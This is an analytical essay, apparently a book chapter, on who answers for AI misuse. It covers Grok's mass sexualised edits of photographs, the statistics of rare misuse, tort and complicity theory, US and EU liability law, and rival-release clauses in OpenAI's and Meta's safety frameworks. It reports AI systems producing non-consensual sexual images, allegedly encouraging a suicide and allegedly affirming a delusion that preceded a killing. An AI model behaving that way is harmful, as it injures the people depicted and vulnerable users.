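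Elon Musk's company xAI had far more control over its chatbot Grok, because Grok ran on xAI's own servers. xAI promoted Grok as a truth-seeking assistant, and its rules forbade pornographic depictions of real people. In late December 2025, Grok made it easy to edit photographs posted on the social network X. Users began asking Grok to undress women in the photographs or put them in bikinis, and it often posted the results publicly.

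The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X over 11 days, used an AI system to help classify them, and scaled up the result. It estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women, over nine days, and put the minimum at 1.8 million.

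The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects the figure of 3 million. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample, and chance alone could shift it by a fifth either way. The definition matters more than chance, because the group counted swimwear as well as nudity. It also did not examine users' requests, so its total does not separate people who had consented from those who had not. If only a tenth of the images in the Times's lower figure were non-consensual, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days.

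On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. If xAI could add that restriction within three weeks, it could probably have done so before launch. xAI had also had a warning in August 2025, when a journalist testing the "spicy" mode of Grok's video generator received a topless video of a famous singer without asking for nudity.

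Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations the same month, and California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing the images. The European Union then passed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which bans systems that produce such images.

| Product | Claimed best use | When the harm became public | First response |
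|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | Fighting terrorism and serious crime | 2016, six years after NSO's founding | Human rights policy in 2019 |
| Clearview AI | Police investigations | Early 2020, over a year after private use began | Code of conduct within weeks |
| Stable Diffusion | Art | 2023 for abuse imagery, about a year after release | Filtered training data in later versions only |
| Grok image editing | General assistance | Within days | Restrictions within three weeks |

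The delays depended largely on how visible the misuse was. Pegasus is hidden from its victims, while Grok posted its output publicly, where anyone could count it. A lack of complaints is therefore much better evidence of safety for a product like Grok than for one like Pegasus.

### What studies of ordinary use can and cannot see

Four scandals don't show how people typically use technology. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations without any person reading them. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Programming, which gets much of the attention, made up 4.2%.

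The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's model Claude, sorts conversations by the job tasks they resemble. In its January 2026 edition, computing and mathematical tasks accounted for about a third of conversations on Claude's consumer service. In both studies, typical use is routine and legal.

Neither study was designed to find misuse. The ChatGPT sample left out banned accounts, where OpenAI had already found misuse. It also left out users who had said they were under 18 or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. The Economic Index relies on a US government list of occupational tasks that does not include fraud, so a phishing email may well count as marketing copy. The text of a request also does not show what the user did with the answer or whom it affected.

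In August 2025 Anthropic reported that its investigators had found that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. This does not contradict the Economic Index, because one person's conversations would be too few to notice among a million others.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose that a tool has a billion users and that one in 100,000 misuses it. The misuse rate is 0.001%, and the number of people misusing it is

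1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000.

If 10,000 people each ran one successful fraud as large as the $5,400 fake kidnapping, their victims would lose $54 million. At the same rate of one in 100,000, a random sample of 1.1 million conversations would contain about 11 harmful ones, which would round to zero in a table of percentages.

So critics can be right that a product helps thousands of people do harm even if the company is right that nearly everyone uses it well. The number of offenders alone does not measure the harm, since one person with a cloned voice may ruin one family while another steals from 17 organisations. The calculation also leaves out how many of the 10,000 would have done the same harm with another tool.

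Misuse is also harder to stop when it is rare. On a service with a billion users, a misuse classifier that caught all 10,000 offenders and wrongly flagged only one honest user in 1,000 would flag about a million honest people, so 99% of the flagged accounts would be innocent. Banning them all would do a great deal of damage to honest users. A company can reasonably refuse to do that, but it then needs a second check to separate the offenders from the honest users.

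As with voice cloning, the people harmed are often not the ones who benefit. A drug arrest made with Pegasus in one country does not help a reporter in El Salvador whose phone the same spyware has infected. Many of the women whose photographs Grok altered did not use it and had never agreed to its terms of service. Satisfaction surveys and subscription figures do not include these people.

A launch demonstration misses harmful uses too, because the seller picks the example. In 2019 Clearview asked an acquaintance of Ton-That's to help test its accuracy on the faces of 834 federal and state legislators. The app identified all of them, but politicians have many pictures online, so the test was close to the easiest one available. It also didn't test what a jealous or violent person might do with the app.

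### Harms that did not appear

Critics choose their examples as well. A list of Pegasus, Clearview, Stable Diffusion and Grok leaves out the many products that nobody misused in any memorable way, and no one investigates a harm that didn't happen. Critics have also made confident predictions that turned out wrong.

AI disinformation in the 2024 elections is the best-known example. OpenAI had worried about machine-written fake news when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, and by January 2024 experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum had ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. Countries with about half the world's population were due to vote that year, and image generators and voice cloning had become cheap.

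The predicted surge of AI misinformation in the 2024 elections did not happen. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined cases from a database that *Wired* magazine had compiled from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, which included campaign material and a candidate's own speech in another language. For the deceptive cases, they argued that someone could have produced similar content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

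This evidence is limited because a database built from news reports misses private messages and undetected fakes, and Meta was assessing its own platforms. AI fakes did circulate, including calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in January 2024 in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Still, if AI fakes had swung several national elections, these counts would probably be different.

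In later experiments, reported in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot arguing for a candidate shifted some voters' preferences by several points on a 100-point scale, with larger effects in Canada and Poland than in the United States. The volunteers had agreed to talk to the chatbot, so they gave it more attention than most political messages get. The study shows that AI can persuade people, but not whether campaigns can get enough voters to listen.

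The failed prediction overestimated how much a shortage of fake material was limiting propagandists. They already had plenty but struggled to reach people who did not already agree with them. Fake sexual images of real people, by contrast, cause harm once they circulate, whether or not anyone believes them. Someone faking a kidnapping needs to convince only one frightened parent. Forecasts of misuse are more credible when the tool supplies what the wrongdoer lacked, and companies could apply that test to their own products before launch.

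## Does the user's wrongdoing excuse the company?

Emad Mostaque was right to say, in defence of Stable Diffusion, that people are responsible for how they use a tool. Whoever faked the kidnapping of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter committed a serious crime, however careless the supplier of the cloned voice may have been. The further claim that the caller's guilt clears the supplier needs its own argument. Philosophers have offered several, and courts have considered similar ones in cases against the makers of cars, guns and video recorders.

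### Are tools neutral?

In "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" (2014), the philosopher Joseph Pitt argues that tools are neutral because only people have values, which they show in what they choose to do. He adds that many people with different aims help design any complicated object, and that nobody who inspects the finished object can point to a value in it.

Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argues that a design can favour some people and some uses over others. Its most famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the official Robert Moses supposedly kept too low for buses so that poor and black New Yorkers could not reach the beach. Bernward Joerges later cast doubt on the story, partly because buses were banned from the parkways anyway. Winner's tomato harvester is a better example because it doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. Researchers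 at the University of California developed a machine that only large farms could afford, and by Winner's figures the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

Pitt could reply that the harvester had effects, not values, and that may be the better description, but it would not excuse the company. If all values belong to people, they belong to designers as well as users, and somebody at each voice-cloning company decided whether a ticked box was enough proof of consent. Winner's argument shows that designers make choices, but not which choices are wrong, since a design that favours a harmful use may still be the best one available.

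In 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Ng made a legal version of the neutrality claim, arguing that only particular applications of AI should create liability, never the general model underneath. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should bear no liability for misuse, but he also thinks courts should limit that liability carefully.

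### The free act of another person

A different argument is that, although the company made choices, the user's later choice counts for more. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that lawyers and ordinary people usually trace a harm back to a free, deliberate and informed human act and stop there. By this reasoning, someone who leaves petrol in a shed does not cause the fire when an arsonist uses it to burn down the neighbour's house. This view has some appeal because it treats the arsonist as a person who could have refrained.

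A third party's free act does not always excuse the person who made it possible. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the owner had asked him to lock it. A thief walked in and took jewellery, and the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable. The thief acted freely, but the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. Hart and Honoré accepted exceptions of this kind. Given these exceptions, a user's free act cannot settle whether a company is responsible, because one must first know whether the company had a duty to guard against that act. Holding the decorator responsible also did not reduce the thief's blame, because blame is not a fixed quantity that people divide between them.

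### Harm that the seller foresees but does not intend

Companies often say they never intended the misuse. Lack of intent can matter under the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas. A person may do something with a foreseen bad effect if the act is permissible in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. The standard example is a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for pain, knowing it may shorten the patient's life.

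A seller of voice cloning easily meets the first two conditions. It usually meets the third as well, because nobody had to defraud Del Mastro for Allen Braude to get his voice back. A seller that gets much of its income from criminals has a weaker case, because the misuse then funds the business. For other sellers, the answer depends on the fourth condition, which only tells them to weigh the benefits against the harms.

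In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer added a requirement to the doctrine. Soldiers who foresee civilian deaths must also try to reduce them, even at some risk to themselves. If the same holds for sellers, "we never intended it" excuses only the harm that remains after reasonable precautions. Good intentions would not excuse a company that foresaw fraud and skipped a cheap check, even if its product does more good than harm overall.

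### Complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that whether a person shares in a wrong committed by others depends mainly on whether they intended to take part. An airman who helped to firebomb Dresden in 1945 shares responsibility for the deaths, even if the city would have burned without the airman's plane, because the airman deliberately joined the raid. This explains why a small contribution is no excuse, but it is too lenient as a test for sellers. Under this test, a company that knowingly sells to a fraudster but hopes the fraud fails would not be complicit, because it did not intend to take part in the fraud.

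In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that a contributor can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, though sharing it makes the complicity worse. They also consider how bad the main wrong is, how much the contributor helped, how freely the contributor acted, and what the contributor knew or should have known. They hold that complicity can still be the right choice on balance. For example, aid agencies in the Rwandan refugee camps after the 1994 genocide fed killers along with everyone else, but stopping the food would have starved the innocent.

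This account fits technology companies better than Kutz's does, but it does not say how to weigh its factors against one another. It also works best when the contributor knows of a particular wrong. It is much harder to apply to a company that knows one user in 100,000 is a criminal but not which one.

### Negligence

Most careless people do not know in advance whom they will hurt, so negligence law does not require that knowledge. The test is whether the company itself took reasonable care. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that an American claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises.

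American courts presume a broad duty not to create unreasonable risks, but they are more hesitant to impose one when a third party causes the harm. For example, they do not make car dealers check that customers have driving licences. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that US states already disagree about whether gun makers can be liable for mass shootings, and expects similar disagreement over AI.

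A breach is a failure to take reasonable care. Following industry custom helps a defendant but does not prove it was careful, because a whole industry can be careless. Choi nevertheless suggests that AI developers might be better judged by the standard courts use for doctors, who breach their duty only by departing from an established practice of their profession, because developers disagree about methods and requiring a single one might rule out other good ones. Under the doctors' standard, a voice-cloning company that only had users tick a box might not be in breach, since that was arguably the custom when Consumer Reports ran its tests. Choi answers that courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices.

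To prove causation, the claimant must first show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, which is difficult if a determined criminal would have got past the missing safeguard anyway. The claimant must also show that the connection between the breach and the injury is not too remote, and defendants argue that the user's crime makes it so. But under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American case law, a third person's act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime, when the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent.

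The rule generalizes the decorator's case. A consent check is part of reasonable care in voice cloning because some customers will want to impersonate other people, so a company that leaves it out cannot argue that an impersonator broke the chain of causation. But under section 449 the claimant still has to prove that leaving out the check was careless, and courts are free not to follow a restatement.

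Foreseeability matters at several of these stages, and AI companies have made it hard to deny. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the companies' public warnings about misuse are evidence that it is foreseeable. According to Choi, only the general kind of harm needs to have been foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events.

Abungu (2026) goes further in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, arguing that AI agents are opaque partly because developers chose performance over interpretability, so developers should not benefit when the agents behave unexpectedly. For personal injuries, he wants courts to treat harm through malfunction or misuse as foreseeable when they decide whether a duty exists, and to leave the details to later stages. Developers may not have had a free choice between performance and interpretability, since nobody knows how to build an equally capable model whose workings are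 clear, but they did choose to release the model. Ramakrishnan searched for cases in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that dangerous model behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

Del Mastro would probably lose even if she could name the program that cloned her daughter's voice. She lost money but suffered no bodily injury or property damage. American courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial loss, and they compensate emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to cases where an AI itself behaves like a fraudster. That might not help Del Mastro, because the fraudster in her case was human.

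### What reasonable care costs

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), after a barge broke loose and sank in New York harbour while the man who should have been aboard was away. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the size of the reduction.

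Ramakrishnan gives hypothetical figures that fit the test. A developer's model might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. An advanced regime costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

| Step | Extra cost (B) | Fall in risk (P) | Expected harm avoided (P × L) |
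|---|---|---|---|
| No regime to basic | $10 million | 1 percentage point | $2 billion |
| Basic to advanced | $40 million | 0.5 points | $1 billion |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | 0.4 points | $800 million |

Every step is worth far more than it costs, so a company that stopped at the advanced regime would be negligent under Hand's test, even though it had already removed three quarters of the risk.

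Real cases do not come with such figures. For a rare catastrophe, P is close to a guess, and judges usually tell juries only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. B includes what honest users lose as well as what the company spends. Requiring the speaker to read a sentence aloud would have shut out Ezekiel, who had already lost her voice, unless the company offered another way to prove consent. The formula also ignores who gains and who loses.

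### From intended use to foreseeable misuse

Product liability depends on a defect in the product, and in some circumstances the maker must pay even if it was not careless. At first it mainly protected people who used products as the maker intended. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), which established strict liability in California, the court stressed that the injured man had used his power tool as intended.

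In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court agreed with General Motors that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, so the company had no duty to design a car that was safer to crash in. Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, another appeals court rejected that reasoning because carmakers knew that cars crash. That view prevailed. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm.

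Deliberate wrongs can count among those risks. In *Price v. Blaine Kern Artista* (1995), an entertainer was wearing an oversized mask of George Bush when someone pushed him, and the weight of the mask injured his neck. The Supreme Court of Nevada held that a jury should decide whether the maker ought to have foreseen such an attack. Courts have been far less willing to apply this reasoning to ordinary guns, which work as designed when a murderer fires them. Claims over software that follows a criminal's instructions face the same difficulty, and the claimant's best answer is to describe a safer design.

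Product liability also has gaps. As Ramakrishnan notes, it mostly covers commercial distribution, so it may not apply to a stolen model, a model that a company uses only internally, or many open-weight releases. Negligence law can cover all three.

### Five Supreme Court cases on helping wrongdoers

A third body of law, secondary liability, holds one party responsible for another's wrong. The US Supreme Court has decided five important cases on it since 1984, and the companies won four.

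The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) compares the three copyright cases. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued over the Betamax video recorder, which some buyers used to copy films illegally. The Court held that Sony was not liable for selling a device "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. In *Grokster* (2005), a distributor of file-sharing software lost because it had actively encouraged copying, for instance by marketing its program to users of Napster, an earlier service known for pirated music.

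*Cox v. Sony Music* (March 2026) concerned an internet provider that kept serving customers after copyright owners had repeatedly reported them for illegal downloads. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court threw out the verdict and held that contributory infringement requires intent. Claimants can prove intent only by showing that the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, so a company is not liable merely because it knows that particular customers are infringing.

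The other two cases involved violence. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh et al* (2023), the family of one of 39 people killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub accused Facebook, Twitter and Google of aiding the group by letting its supporters use their platforms. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim. It accepted for argument's sake that the companies knew the group's supporters were using the platforms, but required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the attack. It weighed knowledge and assistance together, so weaker proof of one required stronger proof of the other. The companies had treated the group like any other user, and nobody claimed that the attackers had planned the shooting on the platforms.

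Mexico sued seven American gun makers on a similar theory, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it in 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sold guns to traffickers and that the makers knew it. But the makers sold through independent distributors, and Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the makers assisted. Failing to stop a wrong rarely counts as aiding it, and the makers' failure to design serial numbers that criminals could not remove did not count either.

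Kagan contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that the Court had found guilty in 1943 of helping a small-town doctor to supply drugs illegally. The pharmacy sold the doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average physician needed, and gave discounts on the largest orders, after the authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. An AI company would be in similar trouble if it offered a volume discount to an account that the police had identified as a scam operation.

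| Case | Legal basis | What the company knew | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony, 1984 | Copyright | Some buyers would copy illegally | No |
| Grokster, 2005 | Copyright | Users mostly shared pirated files | Yes, because it encouraged them |
| Taamneh, 2023 | Anti-terrorism statute | Terrorists used its platform | No |
| Smith & Wesson, 2025 | Exception to gun makers' immunity | Some dealers sold to traffickers | No |
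| Cox, 2026 | Copyright | Particular customers had repeatedly been reported | No |

In Kutz's terms, the Court wants a company to have joined in the wrongdoing. It gives much less weight to what the company knew and could easily have done, which matters more to Lepora and Goodin. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but criticised the majority for limiting secondary liability unnecessarily. She warned that internet providers now have little reason to act against repeat infringers. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accuse the majority of distorting the ordinary meaning of "intent".

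The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to win copyright lawsuits against AI companies whose users infringe with their tools. *Cox* does not protect a company that infringes copyright itself.

None of the five cases decides whether a company is negligent if it releases a dangerous product without reasonable safeguards. A company can be careless without intending to help a wrongdoer, and the claimant then sues over the company's own conduct. Mexico had to argue that the gun makers were accomplices because a 2005 federal statute blocks most ordinary negligence suits against them. Congress has passed no such statute for AI developers. The Court also left open whether the traffickers' crimes were too remote from the makers' sales, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. A company can also break the law directly,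 as NSO did in the WhatsApp case, and the claimant then doesn't have to show that it aided anyone else.

*Taamneh* may also fit AI less well than it fits social media. The Court described platforms that passed on what their users had written, through algorithms that treated all content alike, whereas a language model can write the phishing email itself. Still, a company that offers the same model to everybody and does not want criminals to use it looks much more like Twitter than like Direct Sales, so claimants will usually do better suing for negligence.

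### AI developers in court

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida issued the first important American ruling on a chatbot maker, letting most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies proceed. Garcia had sued the company, which runs the service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations, and she was not prepared at that stage to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

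In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones, so no appeals court has reviewed the ruling. The ruling does not bind other courts. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Abungu thinks courts and policymakers are becoming more open to calling AI a product.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their teenage son's suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch before Google. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. It also blamed the death partly on Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. Blaming the user is the neutral-tool argument, and this is a hard case for it because the person accused of misuse is also the person who died, and a developer can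 easily foresee that unhappy teenagers will talk to a chatbot.

In two other suits, the person harmed was not the user. In December 2025 a bank acting for a dead woman's estate sued OpenAI, alleging that her son killed her after ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was plotting to kill him. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualised images of her that Grok had made for users. St. Clair's case comes closest to ordinary misuse, since the users asked for the harmful images and Grok produced them.

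Ramakrishnan would make it easier to sue an AI developer when the model itself plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a suicide. The claimant could then reach a jury without further proof that the developer was careless, as a patient can when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside them. The proposal helps less with misuse, because a model that teaches programming well has not malfunctioned if one of its students becomes a hacker. California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

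Developers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Choi reports substantial doubts that it covers AI output, because the system generates that output. Under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating content is a provider of it. A developer can reply that the user's prompt is the real source. When a cloned voice reads out a kidnapper's script, both sides have a point, since the user supplied the words and the company supplied the voice.

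Claimants can sometimes avoid Section 230 by challenging a product's design instead of a message. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles an hour. Character.AI relied on free speech, not Section 230, when it tried to have Garcia's case dismissed, so the ruling on that motion did not clarify the statute's reach.

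### The European directive

The European Union has settled by legislation some of what American judges are still deciding. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly makes software a product, including AI systems. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, such as a volunteer's model, but a company does not avoid liability just by calling a commercial model open. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

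A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding this must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which under the directive's preamble includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The preamble's examples are a machine operator whose attention wanders and the behaviour of children. Neither example involves deliberate crime such as fraud, so it is uncertain how far this part of the test covers it.

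Article 13 is clearer. Once a claimant has proved that a defect helped cause the damage, the manufacturer owes the victim no less because a third party's act, such as a user's wrongdoing, also contributed. The manufacturer may try to recover money from the wrongdoer afterwards.

Courts can also make it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or the product obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. A company remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from software updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

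The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a European in Del Mastro's position could not use it to recover the stolen money. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to ease negligence claims about AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Claims based on fault therefore still depend largely on each country's law.

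### Should society rely on liability?

A major advantage of liability is that it already exists. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that negligence law covers AI by default, while regulation must first be passed. Judges can adapt liability to new technology case by case, and an industry finds it harder to lobby dozens of courts than one agency. Liability can also compensate victims, which a fine paid to the government does not. Lawsuits bring out information too. Allegations like those about OpenAI's shortened testing might never have become public without a claimant who had a reason to investigate.

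Some scholars favor strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even when they took every reasonable precaution. Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with dangers that nobody knows how to prevent, because a court cannot identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model with such a danger can itself be negligent. He also objects that strict liability for all misuse would make a developer pay for thefts committed by anyone who learned programming from its model. Few people would want schools to be liable in this way, and a company under that rule might withhold useful abilities from everyone.

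All forms of liability weaken when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose the developer in the Hand example has assets of $5 billion. A $200 billion catastrophe can cost it only $5 billion. Under strict liability, moving from the basic to the advanced regime costs an extra $40 million and reduces the company's expected liability by 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million. A purely selfish company would therefore stop at the basic regime, for a total expected cost of $60 million.

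Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule works better, because a company that takes enough care can escape liability. That is true if courts would accept the advanced regime, which costs $50 million. But Hand's test requires the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, far more than $60 million. On these figures, a selfish company would choose to be negligent and risk bankruptcy, so it would skip most of the worthwhile precautions despite the threat of lawsuits.

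Cases also take years, and most settle before a court has clarified the law. Harm to elections or public trust rarely gives any one person a claim. Victims often cannot tell which tool a criminal used, and this can favour releasing open weights, which is riskier but leaves the developer without the logs that might prove a hosted service's part in a cyberattack. Under negligence, at least, a jury might hold the choice of open weights against the company.

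A company may also increase its liability by investigating its own product. If a developer tests a model and finds that it helps people make weapons, plaintiffs can later use the report to prove that the developer knew of the danger, and perhaps to win punitive damages. They would have less evidence against a developer that never tested. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same incentive not to test, but regulators can order many of them to do so. Ramakrishnan considers the problem especially serious in AI because the companies hold so much of the knowledge about its dangers.

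Companies also have legal reasons to test. Thorough testing is good evidence of care, as OpenAI's reply to the Raines shows, and a jury may find a company careless for not testing. AI companies continue to publish alarming findings about their own models. But nobody can count the tests they decided not to run, so the size of the deterrent effect on testing is unknown.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could discourage ignorance by imposing extra damages on a developer that harms someone and either failed to look for the danger or had no independent experts checking for it. He doubts that this would be enough. His 2024 article in the *Wall Street Journal* was headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", but by 2026, with dangerous capabilities emerging, he had concluded that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and must give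 outsiders the power to check their work.

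## Does it matter that a rival would release the same thing?

A company can accept some responsibility for what its users do and still argue that it should release a capability because a rival will soon offer the same one whatever it does. On this view, holding back would prevent no harm, and the company would lose revenue and, if it fell behind, influence over how the technology develops. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all written some form of this replaceability argument into their safety frameworks.

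The argument combines a forecast that a rival would release the same thing with a moral premise, usually unstated, that a harmful act is acceptable if someone else would have done it anyway. Either can be wrong even if the other is right.

### The forecast

Suppose a voice-cloning tool with no consent check would lead to 100 frauds a month for two years, or 2,400 in all. Its maker is 90% sure that a rival will launch an equally careless tool four months later. If the maker abstains, it has a 10% chance of preventing all 2,400 frauds and a 90% chance of preventing only the first four months' worth. The expected number prevented is

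0.1 × 2,400 + 0.9 × 400 = 600.

That is a quarter of the total, even though the company was nearly certain that a rival would step in. The calculation assumes that fraudsters would use one tool or the other, so a second tool adds no frauds. If two tools attract more fraudsters than one, abstaining prevents more frauds than calculated.

The argument applies to benefits as well as harms, though its supporters seldom mention this. If a rival will offer the same tool in four months, the rival will also give patients like Allen Braude their voices back, and the company's release only brings that forward by four months. A company that calls the harm inevitable can't take full credit for the good, but it can claim the difference between its own version and the rival's. The argument is therefore strongest for a company whose product is safer than the one it would displace, and weakest for a company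 that cites a rival as its reason for dropping a safeguard.

### The moral premise

Bernard Williams described a person in a similar position in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry but can't find work. He is in poor health and has small children. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the research will continue and a more zealous chemist will take the post.

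If only results count, George should obviously take the job, since his family gains and the weapons research slows down. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that a theory is mistaken if it requires George to give up his deepest convictions because of what another chemist would do.

In Bernard Williams's example, George, a chemist, is certain that someone else will take a weapons research job if he refuses it, whereas a company can't be certain what its rivals will do. A company also has no conscience to betray, although its employees do. Still, the example fits AI companies well, because the best argument made by the colleague urging George to accept is that a reluctant chemist would do less damage than a keen one. Anthropic makes much the same argument about careful and careless developers.

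Jonathan Glover, in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), judged acts by their results, so he had less sympathy for a refusal that changes nothing. But he showed how easily people mistake a small effect for no effect. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bowl. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers still lose all their food.

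Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) considers a case where one person's act makes no difference to the outcome. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Two companies that each release a dangerous tool because the other is about to do so are in the same position. Each is right about what the other will do, but that does little to excuse its own release.

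### OpenAI's and Meta's clauses

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The full text of the *Preparedness Framework* adds that OpenAI would share information to support its claim that its safeguards were more protective.

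The first condition improves on the usual argument because it requires that a rival has already acted, rather than a guess that somebody will. The fourth is weaker than it sounds. If the rival's safeguards stop half of all attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could cut its own to 51% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the third condition would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

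Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, according to the company's *Path to Astra*, which classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

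Meta included the comparison in its definition of critical risk. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a model posed a critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had listed and Meta could not reduce that risk. Meta would stop developing such a model. If a model gave significant help but did not make an attack possible, it fell into a lower category, and Meta would not release it until the risk had been reduced.

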